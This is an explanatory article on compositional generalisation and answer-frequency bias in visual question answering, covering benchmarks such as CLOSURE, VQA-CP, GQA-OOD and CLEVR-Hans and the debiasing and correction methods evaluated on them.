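Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that too much information passes between modules. An older module outputs a full grid of features, with many numbers for each position in the image. Because the modules train together, each can come to depend on details in the outputs of the modules that usually precede it. In CLEVR, the `OR` module only receives results from branches that use spatial relations or no relation, so it may not correctly process the output of a branch that contains `same_size`.

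A vector module passes on much less. It takes the image features hₓ and, as in FiLM, multiplies and shifts them by amounts that depend on the operation and the outputs of earlier steps. It then keeps only the highest value of each feature across the image:

hᵢ = maxpool(features of the image, adjusted for this step)

The vector modules output one vector instead of a grid. Two further experiments tested which part of the design mattered. In one, the older modules also received the image at every step. In the other, the modules shared weights as in the vector design but still output a grid. Neither generalised as well as the vector modules, so reducing the output to a vector seems to be a key part of the improvement. The vector modules still scored only 86.3% on and_mat_spa, compared with 98.1% on similar CLEVR questions.

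Networks without modules still did poorly on unseen combinations. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022), a standard transformer scored 97.4% on CLEVR but 57.4% on CLOSURE. A network made of small transformer modules improved on the transformer's CLOSURE score by more than 30%. It was also given the correct programs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of modules from the benefit of not having to interpret the question.

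### Why the symbolic system failed, and what 36 examples repaired

The code that runs NS-VQA's programs works for any valid combination of operations, but the system's weakness is the network that translates questions into programs. It was trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions with their correct programs, but it often produced the wrong program when a familiar phrase appeared in a new place. Translation errors also affected the vector modules, whose accuracy on or_mat fell from 91.5% with correct programs to 64.9% with programs from a translator.

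To test how easily the models could adapt, Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 training examples for each of the seven tests to the original CLEVR data. When these examples came with correct programs, NS-VQA reached about 100% on all seven tests. When they came with only answers, it scored at least 99.5% on six tests but 51.2% on and_mat_spa.

Without a correct program to copy, the translator samples programs to which it assigns a high probability and learns from those that produce the right answer. For and_mat_spa, it gave the right programs such a low probability that it never sampled them, so it had no successful programs to learn from.

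MAC, which does not write programs, improved from 63.7% to 93.0% on and_mat_spa. But it reached only 80.7% on compare_mat and 83.3% on compare_mat_spa, where NS-VQA was almost perfect. The program-based systems either adapted almost completely or failed, while MAC usually improved but often remained less accurate than on similar CLEVR questions.

Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, tried to make the translator itself more systematic. They borrowed the idea that regular patterns survive in human language because each generation can learn them from limited examples. A new translator learns from the previous one's programs, but its training stops before it can memorise their quirks. The cycle then repeats. With only 100 correct programs, this method did about as well on CLEVR as earlier methods that used 1,000 or 18,000. It also did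 better on CLOSURE than the same kind of network trained without the repeated cycles.

### The conflict between SQOOP and CLOSURE

The older modules generalised perfectly on SQOOP when connected in a tree, but failed on CLOSURE even when given the correct programs. Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy and left it for future work.

One possible explanation is that SQOOP changes only the characters in a question, while CLOSURE changes which operations occur together. Every SQOOP question uses the same layout, so the relation module always receives the outputs of two modules that locate characters. In CLOSURE, a module can receive a kind of input that it never received in training. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by adding new layouts to SQOOP.

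The perfect result on SQOOP also depended on the training images. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) pointed out that each SQOOP image contains five characters, so a model sees many pairs that never occur in its training questions. They made a harder version in which each image shows only the two characters in the question, and each character always appears with the same partner. The tree networks' accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 84% with Find modules and 88.5% with Residual modules.

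One study mainly examined how finely to divide a network into modules. It compared a single module for all operations, one for each group of related operations (such as those about colour) and one for every operation. It also varied the division separately for the image encoder, the reasoning modules and the final classifier. On questions about handwritten digits with new combinations of colour, size and brightness, using one module per group worked best, especially in the image encoder. Using ten times as many training examples did not help.

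D'Amario and colleagues then gave the vector-module network a separate image encoder for each of eight groups of operations. Its accuracy on the new colour-shape pairs in CoGenT rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar pairs fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions that ask for an object's shape but fell from 89% to 79% on questions that compare two objects' shapes.

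This study mostly tests new combinations of properties and objects, so it does not settle the conflict. A small pilot experiment suggested that the study's modules can generalise less well when the training programs cover a biased set of layouts, a setting closer to the problem in CLOSURE. The best way to divide a network may therefore depend on what kind of combination is new.

### COVR: new reasoning steps with photographs

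*COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) extended these tests to photographs. Each question is about up to five images, so it can involve operations such as "all", "none" and counting across images. The dataset has about 262,000 questions generated from scene graphs, each with a program. A distractor image for "a man catching a frisbee and wearing jeans" might show a woman in jeans catching a frisbee, or a man in jeans catching a ball.

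Scene graphs can omit things that appear in a photograph, so Bogin and colleagues trained models to filter out distractors that contain what the question describes. Crowd workers then checked the development and test questions and rejected 17%.

To create a compositional test, the researchers remove certain questions from the training set. For example, a model might see "all" with simple descriptions and see complex descriptions in other questions, but never see the two together. They score generalisation as

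(accuracy − text-only accuracy) / (accuracy with ordinary training − text-only accuracy)

A score of 0% means the model did no better than one that cannot see the images, and 100% means it did as well as a model trained on the same number of questions, including some of the kind being tested. The table shows several results for VisualBERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text. The first three numeric columns are accuracies in percent.

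| Missing from training | Text only | Without such questions | Ordinary training | Generalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain pairs of words | 47.5 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 93% |
| counting with a property, as in "three black dogs" | 41.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 82% |
| counting with a complex description | 40.5 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 81% |
| a random fifth of program structures | 43.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 32% |
| "all" with a complex description | 50.8 | 57.7 | 77.3 | 26% |
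| yes/no questions about a property | 49.6 | 0.0 | 75.4 | below 0% |

The score was 70% or lower in 10 of the 21 tests, including those that allowed a few training examples. Bogin and colleagues suggest that models are worse at combining large structures than small ones. The 93% score for new pairs of words supports this, but the 81% score for counting with complex descriptions does not fit it well.

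The 0.0% accuracy in the last row needs a different explanation, because random yes/no answers would be right half the time. The model was trained on questions like "Is the table dark or tan?" and tested on questions like "Is the towel pink?" It probably answered with a colour. If so, it failed to recognise what type of answer the question required, and the score is little evidence of whether it could find the towel.

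Even with ordinary training, VisualBERT scored only 57.9% on test questions that people had reworded into natural English, while humans scored 91.9%. A low score on new combinations may therefore be partly due to difficulties unrelated to novelty, which is why it matters to compare it with the score under ordinary training.

### Combining parts from words and images

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sourced Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, point out that the parts of a new combination can come from the question, the image, or both. For example, "white" might be a word in the question while the dog it describes appears only in the image. Their benchmark, GQA-MSCG, covers new pairs of two words, two things in the image, and one word and one thing in the image.

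The benchmark takes words from the GQA questions and the names of objects and properties from the scene graphs. A pair is new if both parts occur in the GQA training set but never in the same example. The benchmark has 5,000 questions for each type of pair and for each mixture of types, or 35,000 in total. The table shows accuracy in percent. CFR is a small VQA model, and the other two are large vision-language models.

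| Model | Two words | Two things in the image | One of each | All three types in one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 74.8 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 72.2 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 66.3 |

CFR and LLaVA-1.6 do worst when all three types occur together, whereas Qwen-VL does worst on new pairs of things in the image. However, these results are weak evidence of a failure to generalise, because all three models scored lower on an ordinary GQA test (70.3%, 64.3% and 55.0%, respectively) than they did overall on GQA-MSCG. The two tests use different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but these results do not show that the new pairs made the questions harder.

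Part of the reason may be that a question counts as having a new pair if any two parts of the example have never occurred together, even if one of them is a background object that is irrelevant to the answer. In CLOSURE, by contrast, a model has to use the new combination to follow the question's program.

Li and colleagues also propose a training method that encourages a model to represent matching words and images similarly, such as the word "dog" and a picture of a dog. For each word or part of an image, the method retrieves similar examples from other questions and images and adds their features to those of the original. This raised overall accuracy on GQA-MSCG by 1.8 points for CFR and 3.0 points for Qwen-VL. It also raised their accuracy on the ordinary GQA test by 1.4 and 1.1 points, so some of the improvement probably doesn't come from better handling of new combinations.

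## Changing how often each answer occurs between training and test

CLEVR's generator evens out how often each answer occurs by discarding questions. This is usually too expensive when people have written the questions and answers, so researchers who work with photographs have tried other methods. VQA v2 adds a second image to most questions, VQA-CP moves questions between the training and test sets, and GQA-OOD scores rare and common answers separately.

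### How much a question about a photograph gives away

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how accurately questions in VQA v1, the original 2015 dataset, could be answered without the image. Always answering "yes" scored 27.4%, and a network given only the question scored 48.2%. With the image, MCB, an attention model that had won that year's VQA competition, scored 60.4%.

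These percentages are averages of partial marks. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns

min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer therefore gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it.

The opening words of a question are often enough for a good guess. In VQA v1, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. One reason is that people looked at the picture while writing the questions. They rarely asked about a clock tower unless they could see one, so the answer to "Is there a clock ...?" is "yes" 98% of the time.

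### VQA v2: a second image for each question

A model can learn which answers go with which questions even if every answer is equally common across the dataset, so Goyal and colleagues tried to make the answer to each question less predictable. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original image, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image.

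The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of images and questions, almost twice as many as VQA v1. The answers to each type of question are also less predictable, with an average entropy 56% higher than in VQA v1. Models trained on VQA v1 did worse on the new dataset. MCB's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and retraining it on an equal amount of VQA v2 data raised it only to 56.1%.

However, a question-only network trained on VQA v2 still scored 43.0%. It gives the same answer for both images in a pair, so it can be right about at most one when their answers differ. If every image of a yellow banana were paired with one of a banana of another colour, "yellow" would still be correct half the time.

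Many questions also have no proper partner. For 22% of the VQA v1 questions, the workers found no suitable image among the 24. This often happened when images with a different answer were rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow, so some of the strongest cues remained. For about 9% of questions, the second image turned out to have the same answer as the first.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) point out a more basic problem: VQA v2's training and test sets still have similar answer frequencies, so a model can benefit from learning them.

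### VQA-CP: the common answers become rare

Agrawal and colleagues created VQA-CP, short for "VQA under changing priors", by dividing the existing questions differently. There are two versions, one made from VQA v1 and one from VQA v2. The procedure is:

1. Merge the original training and validation questions. (The answers to the original test questions are not public.)
2. Group questions that have the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into a different group.
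3. Put one unassigned group into the test set.
4. List the words in the test groups' opening phrases and answers that the training set does not yet cover. Find the unassigned group that covers the most of them, and put it into the training set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test set has about a third of the questions, then put the remaining groups into the training set.

Because each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, an answer that is common for certain opening words in training should be absent for the same words in the test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

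Step 4 ensures that most words in the test set also appear in training. Otherwise, a model could fail simply because an answer such as "black" was missing from its training data. In version 2, the training questions contain 99.0% of the words in the test questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.7% of the test answers.

Nearly every test image in VQA-CP must also appear in the training set, with different questions. The training set uses about 121,000 images and the test set about 98,000, but both are drawn from VQA v2's training and validation sets, which have only about 123,000 images in total. A low score on VQA-CP is therefore not due to unfamiliar images.

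The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained and tested on each dataset. SAN is a model that applies attention to the image in two steps.

| Model | VQA v2, all questions | VQA-CP v2, all questions | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Question-only network | 43.0 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| Neural module network | 51.6 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
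| SAN | 52.0 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

All of these models did worse than random guessing on yes/no questions, which shows that they had learned which answer was more common in training. That answer was usually wrong in the test. MCB lost 37 points on yes/no questions but only 11 on "other" questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number.

The method in the first row should score zero, because no group is in both sets. It scores 8.8% because the ten people who answered each question did not always agree, so an answer can earn marks without being the most popular.

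### Methods that reduce reliance on answer frequencies

VQA-CP led to many "debiasing" methods, which are meant to stop a model from relying on answer frequencies. Agrawal and colleagues proposed one themselves, a network called GVQA. One part of it finds the relevant place in the image and recognises what is there. This part does not receive the question's opening words, so for "What color is the dog?" it cannot learn that questions beginning "What color is the" usually have the answer "white". A separate part predicts what kind of answer the question needs.

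GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, six points more than SAN, the model it is built from. Its accuracy on yes/no questions was 58.0%, compared with SAN's 38.4%, but on "other" questions it scored 22.1%, almost the same as SAN's 21.7%. On VQA v2 it scored about four points lower than SAN.

Later methods mostly changed the training instead of the network:

- **Sampling.** Researchers choose training questions so that every answer is equally common for each question type. This raised one network's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 42.1%.
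- **Adversarial training.** A second network tries to guess the answer from the main network's encoding of the question. Training changes the encoding to make this harder. A 2018 version raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.2%, but accuracy on "other" questions fell by more than ten points.
- **Human attention.** Researchers train the model to use the parts of the image that people consider relevant. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, cite a later experiment in which random parts of the image worked at least as well. The benefit therefore probably did not come from looking in the right place.
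- **Combination with a biased model.** During training, a model that knows only the question helps to produce the answer, so the main network has less reason to learn the same patterns.

RUBi is a well-known example of the last kind. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, add a question-only branch to an ordinary VQA network. For each possible answer, the branch outputs a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask, which multiplies the main network's scores:

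masked scores = f(q, v) ⊙ σ(n(q))

Here f(q, v) is the main network's list of scores for question q and image v, and n(q) is the branch's output. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists answer by answer. The masked scores are then converted into probabilities. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct answer, and a larger loss generally causes a larger change to the network.

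Cadene and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?" Most bananas in the training set are yellow, so the mask favours "yellow".

| Banana in the image | Probability of the correct answer, without and with the mask | Loss, without and with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.22, 0.06 |
| green | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.69, 1.20 |

The mask makes the network learn less from examples with yellow bananas, which it could get right without the image, and more from examples with green ones. A separate loss trains the branch to answer from the question alone. After training, Cadene and colleagues remove the branch and use only the main network.

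RUBi raised the baseline network's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5% to 47.1%, but lowered it by about two points on VQA v2. The whole improvement on VQA-CP v2 came from questions with few plausible answers. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on "other" questions.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine the two models differently. Their biased model sees only which of 65 standard openings the question has. If it gives an answer the probability b, and the main network gives it the probability p, the combined probability is proportional to

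p × bᵍ

The simplest version, which sets g to 1 for every question, raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. In Learned-Mixin, the network sets g separately for each question and can make it close to zero when the biased model is unlikely to help. For instance, g was 5.61 for a question about the number of animals when the answer was "2", the usual answer to such questions, and 0.17 for an image with 17 birds.

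Learned-Mixin scored 48.7%. The network can bypass the method by making g zero everywhere and learning the answer frequencies itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. With the penalty, it scored about 52%. They chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they acknowledged was an important caveat.

### How guessing can beat the debiasing methods

Teney and colleagues examined these results in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* and concluded that high VQA-CP scores often do not reflect better generalisation. Their subtitle refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

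Most of the methods depend on how VQA-CP was built. For a given opening phrase, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a model can do well by preferring answers that were rare in training. Suppose 80% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and 20% are "no", and the test set has the opposite proportions. Inverting the training frequencies gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "yes" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "no", which are 20% and 80% of their total. The table shows how often different ways of guessing would be right.

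| Way of guessing | Questions like those in training | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random, "yes" 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% |
| At random, "yes" 20% of the time (inverted frequencies) | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% |
| Always "yes" | 80% | 20% |
| Always "no" | 20% | 80% |

None of these strategies uses the image or anything in the question after its opening words. But anyone who looked only at the test scores would conclude that inverting the frequencies had made the guesser much more robust.

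Teney and colleagues tried this on the real dataset. They also held out 8,000 training questions to test the same trained model in-distribution. The next table compares their simple methods with published ones. BUTD is a standard attention network that works on detected objects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
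|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| RUBi | not reported | 47.1 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | not reported | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Random guesses from inverted frequencies | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| BUTD, never giving its top answer | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| BUTD with random images, weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
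| BUTD with random images, weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

Random guessing beat every published method in their comparison on yes/no and number questions. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, higher than the 68% in the example, probably because many question types have answers split more unevenly than 80/20. It failed completely on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers.

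In the last two rows, the network also sees each training question with an image taken from a different question, and training penalises it for still giving the original answer. The weight sets the strength of this penalty. With a weight of 12, this simple method had a higher overall test score than any published method, but its accuracy on the held-out training questions fell by more than ten points.

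Researchers would have missed most of that fall with their usual check, which was to retrain the method on VQA v2 and measure in-distribution accuracy there. On VQA v2, the score fell only from 59.9% to 57.2%. Paired images in that dataset make "yes" and "no" about equally common, so inverting their frequencies has little effect. The retrained network is also a different model from the one tested on VQA-CP.

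VQA-CP has no validation set, and most researchers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This is risky even with ordinary data, and worse here because the test set is supposed to represent conditions the designer doesn't know about. Choosing settings by overall test score can also mislead. With the random-image method, a weight of 12 gives a better overall test score than a weight of 5, but worse results on "other" questions and on the held-out training questions.

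Teney and colleagues think some of the improvement may be a real gain in generalisation. With a weight of 5, accuracy on "other" questions rose by two points in the test and fell by about two in the in-distribution check. That rise is far smaller than the 12-point gain in the overall score.

They still consider VQA-CP useful and recommend that researchers:

- test the same trained model on 8,000 held-out training questions and on the VQA-CP test set
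- concentrate on "other" questions, which are much harder to answer by guessing
- tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and check that a stronger version of the method has a stronger effect
- average small improvements over several training runs

They suggest that future benchmarks include several test sets with different kinds and degrees of change from the training data, because VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. A method that merely inverts how often each answer follows those words in training would then do badly on some of the test sets.

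### GQA-OOD: rare and common answers in one test

Kervadec and colleagues also object that VQA-CP's changes are unrealistic. Most roses are red, and a model should be able to learn this and still recognise a blue one. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, is based on GQA, whose questions were generated by a program from scene graphs of photographs. It keeps GQA's ordinary training set and changes only which validation and test questions are used and how they are scored.

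GQA already sorts its questions into narrow groups, such as questions about the colour of roses. Kervadec and colleagues keep the groups with uneven answers. To measure this, they divide the entropy of a group's answers by the highest value possible for that number of answers:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i and d is the number of different answers. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common, and only groups with a result below 0.9 are kept. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group.

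Suppose a group has 60 red roses, 20 pink, 15 white and 5 yellow. The formula gives 0.77, so the group stays. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, which puts the limit at 30. Pink, white and yellow therefore count as rare, and red as common.

Researchers score the same trained model on each kind of answer, so they do not need to retrain it for the in-distribution result. The benchmark also has a validation set with rare answers, so they do not need to tune on the test set. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

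| Model | Rare answers | Common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 24.0 | 34.8 |
| BUTD | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| BUTD with RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| BAN, another attention network | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| MMN, a modular network | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| LXMERT, a pretrained transformer | 49.8 | 57.7 |

Every model did worse on rare answers. The test has only 1,063 questions with rare answers, so differences of two or three points between models may be due to chance.

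RUBi and Learned-Mixin lowered accuracy on both common and rare answers. Learned-Mixin had one of the best scores on VQA-CP, but here it lost about ten points on the rare answers it should have helped with. Kervadec and colleagues left out its extra penalty because the method worked better on GQA without it. These drops support the view that much of the gain on VQA-CP depended on how that dataset was built.

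The gap grows as the definition of "rare" gets stricter. On the rarest answers, the models' accuracy was about 30 points below their overall accuracy. LXMERT wrongly gave a common answer to 25% of the questions with rare answers under the standard definition, and to 42% under a much stricter one.

A transformer that received the true objects instead of an image was almost equally accurate on rare and common answers. Kervadec and colleagues see this as evidence that a model with perfect vision depends less on answer frequencies. When a network can't distinguish a red rose from a pink one, guessing "red", the more common answer, is reasonable. But rare things also appear less often in training, so a network may be worse at recognising them. The accuracy gap between rare and common answers therefore only partly measures guessing.

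The overall GQA score barely reflects how much a model relies on answer frequencies. Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD separately on GQA's balanced training questions and on the original unbalanced ones. Overall validation accuracy was only slightly lower with unbalanced training (59.8%, against 60.7% with balanced training), but accuracy on the rarest answers was 18.3% instead of 24.6%.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

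GQA-OOD and VQA-CP each reorganise a single dataset, so the questions and answers in training and test have the same style. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) instead trained two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on one of four datasets and tested them on all four. The datasets were VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz, which contains questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs.

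The models always did better when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The smallest gap was 5.3 points, and the largest gaps were on VizWiz. Some of the errors came from the style of the questions. ViLBERT correctly answered 48% of the VQA v2 questions whose answer was "chair", but only 38% of those in GQA. Such questions in VQA v2 are mostly about what someone is sitting on, while those in GQA are about what kind of furniture something is.

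Strict scoring made the gaps look larger than they were. The standard method compares a model's words with those of the human answers, so it marks "on table" wrong if the expected answer is "table", and "white and blue" wrong for a plane that people called "white". When people judged ViLBERT's answers instead, accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points. It usually rose more when the training and test datasets differed, because the model had not learned the expected style of answer. The gaps shrank but did not disappear.

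Under the standard scoring, a version of ViLBERT that chose from a fixed list of answers usually beat a version that wrote its own. When human judges scored the answers, the version that wrote its own did better on all four datasets.

Strict marking probably matters less for VQA-CP, because the same people wrote its training and test answers in the same style. Strict marking also can't easily explain why models did worse than chance on yes/no questions.

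### Pretrained models and results since 2025

Pretraining on images and text improves scores on VQA-CP but does not close the gap with VQA v2. In the 2022 study, the version of ALBEF that generates its answers scored 61.4% on VQA v2 and 36.6% on VQA-CP without such pretraining. After pretraining on 14 million images, it scored 72.1% and 49.6%, which narrowed the gap only from 24.8 to 22.5 points.

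VQA-CP remains in use. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes it as the main benchmark for studying bias in VQA models. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.3% on version 2 with LXMERT, compared with about 52% for Learned-Mixin in 2019. The two figures are hard to compare because LXMERT is a stronger network and its pretraining data may have included some of the test questions. An overall score also includes yes/no questions, which Teney and colleagues showed are easy to exploit.

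A model can also score well on VQA-CP when the answer frequencies no longer change between training and test. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan et al., 2025) trained PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter generative model, on VQA v2. It scored 86.3% on VQA v2's validation set and 86.2% on the VQA-CP test set. But it was not trained on VQA-CP's own training set, so "yes" was not unusually common in its training data for the question types whose test answer is "no". VQA-CP also draws its test questions from VQA v2's training and validation sets. About two thirds of the questions in those two sets are in the training set, so PaliGemma had probably trained on many of the test questions.

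The same model did worse on other datasets. It scored 71.7% on VQA-CounterExamples, a test of shortcuts that combine the question and the image, and 22.9% on VizWiz.

Huang and colleagues also trained PaliGemma on a tenth of GQA's training questions. Its score rose from 41.4% to 67.0% on GQA and from 29.3% to 54.0% on GQA-OOD. The gap between the two was 12 points before this training and 13 points after, so most of it did not come from learning GQA's answer frequencies during the training. The model may have learned similar frequencies in pretraining, or the GQA-OOD questions may be harder.

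Larger models can also favour particular answers. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tests a method that corrects a model's direct answers using descriptions of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is an open model with about four times as many parameters as the others in the main tests. Its direct answers were wrong for 9.8% of the questions on a CLEVR counting test and 40.5% on a test called VAW-Pairs. Using its own descriptions improved accuracy by about 8% on each test, so the model could often describe the relevant details but still answered wrongly when asked directly.

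On GQA, the paper also checked whether errors in the answer key could explain the method's gains. One author labelled 120 of the questions whose answers had changed, without seeing the key or the models' answers. The estimated gain was 11.0% with the new labels and 10.5% with the GQA labels, so errors in the key do not seem to explain the gain.

For general-purpose models, researchers often don't know how common each answer was in the training data, so they cannot build a test like VQA-CP by moving questions between the training and test sets. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) instead uses image generators to create unusual pictures, such as a zebra with an atypical coat. Each question starts with a fact that suggests the usual answer and is paired with three images. That answer is right for one image and wrong for the other two, so a model that ignores the images and gives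 the usual answer will fail on those two.

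## Planting a false cue in the training images

Researchers who generate their own images can choose a false cue, put it in every training image of a class and remove it from the test images. Stammer and colleagues did this in CLEVR-Hans, which uses CLEVR's generator but has no questions. A model has to name each image's class, which depends on the objects in the scene.

### Three class rules and two planted cues

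The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | a small metal cube and a small sphere | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | no planted cue | no planted cue |

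Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. The validation set contains the same cues as the training set, so it serves as the in-distribution test. No image satisfies the complete rule of more than one class, but a large grey cube without a large cylinder can appear in images of any class.

The rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" therefore fits the training images as well as the intended rule does. A person who saw only those images might also conclude that the cube has to be grey. A low test score shows that a model learned an unintended rule, but not that the rule was a poor inference from the training data.

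CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with planted cues, and some of the class rules involve position or counting. In one class, every image has a cyan object in front of two red ones. The cyan object is always a small cube in the training images but can have any shape and size in the test images.

### Why the position of the cue matters

In Decoy-MNIST, an older dataset of handwritten digits, the false cue is a coloured spot in the corner of the image. If a network relies on the spot, a heat map of the pixels that influenced its decision can reveal this by highlighting the corner instead of the digit. A researcher can then fix the problem simply by training the network to ignore the corners.

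A heat map is much less useful when the false cue lies on the relevant object, as with the colours in ColorMNIST. In CLEVR-Hans3, the heat map should highlight the large cube whether the network has learned the intended rule or also requires the cube to be grey. Training the network to ignore that part of the image would also stop it from using information it needs.

### How far accuracy fell

Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with a neuro-symbolic system. The neuro-symbolic system first uses Slot Attention, an object-centric network, to list each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. A small transformer then predicts the class from this list. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five training runs. "Corrected" means that training also included feedback about what the model should rely on.

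| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network, corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neuro-symbolic | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The ordinary network's 70.3% is almost exactly what complete reliance on grey would produce. If the eight colours are equally likely in the test, the large cube is grey in one image in eight. A model that recognised class 1 only when the large cube was grey, but made no other mistakes, would be right on 12.5% of class 1 and all of classes 2 and 3, an average of 70.8%.

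The same network had little trouble with class 2, so it seems to have ignored the metal cue. Material may have been harder to see than colour because the researchers had shrunk the images to 128 × 128 pixels. Whatever the reason, this network's score is evidence about only one of the two cues.

The neuro-symbolic system's uncorrected score is more surprising, because its Slot Attention network was trained on the original CLEVR scenes, where large cubes come in every colour, and could correctly report that a cube was red. But the transformer that received the network's list of objects was trained on class 1 images in which every large cube was grey, and the system classified just 53.0% of the class 1 test images correctly. A list of objects makes both the relevant properties and the false cue easier to use.

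Both models did better on CLEVR-Hans7, even on the classes it shares with the smaller version. Stammer and colleagues suggest that this is because large grey cubes can also appear in images of the additional classes, which makes grey a weaker sign of class 1.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

The correction method is called explanatory interactive learning. A person examines which features the model relied on and marks those that should matter. Training then penalises any difference between the two:

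loss = classification loss + λ × (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²

Here N is the number of images, and e_id is the importance of feature d to the model's decision on image i. The person's feedback, A_id, is 1 if the feature should matter and 0 if it should not. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the neuro-symbolic system, the features are the properties of each object. Suppose an image contains a large grey cube, and the model relies mostly on its colour. With invented importance values, the calculation for this object might be:

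| Property | Feedback | Importance before correction | Squared difference | Importance after correction | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| cube | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| grey | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| total | | | 1.49 | | 0.03 |

Both rules fit the training images, so the classification loss could be the same before and after. The extra term pushes the model toward the intended rule.

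For the ordinary network, the features are regions of the image, and the feedback marks the outlines of the relevant objects. This correction moved the heat maps onto the right objects but raised test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by less than half a point. An outline marks the whole cube as relevant, so the network could still rely on the cube's colour. Correcting the neuro-symbolic system's use of properties raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%. The corrected transformer was almost perfect when given the true properties of every object, so some of the remaining errors came from perception.

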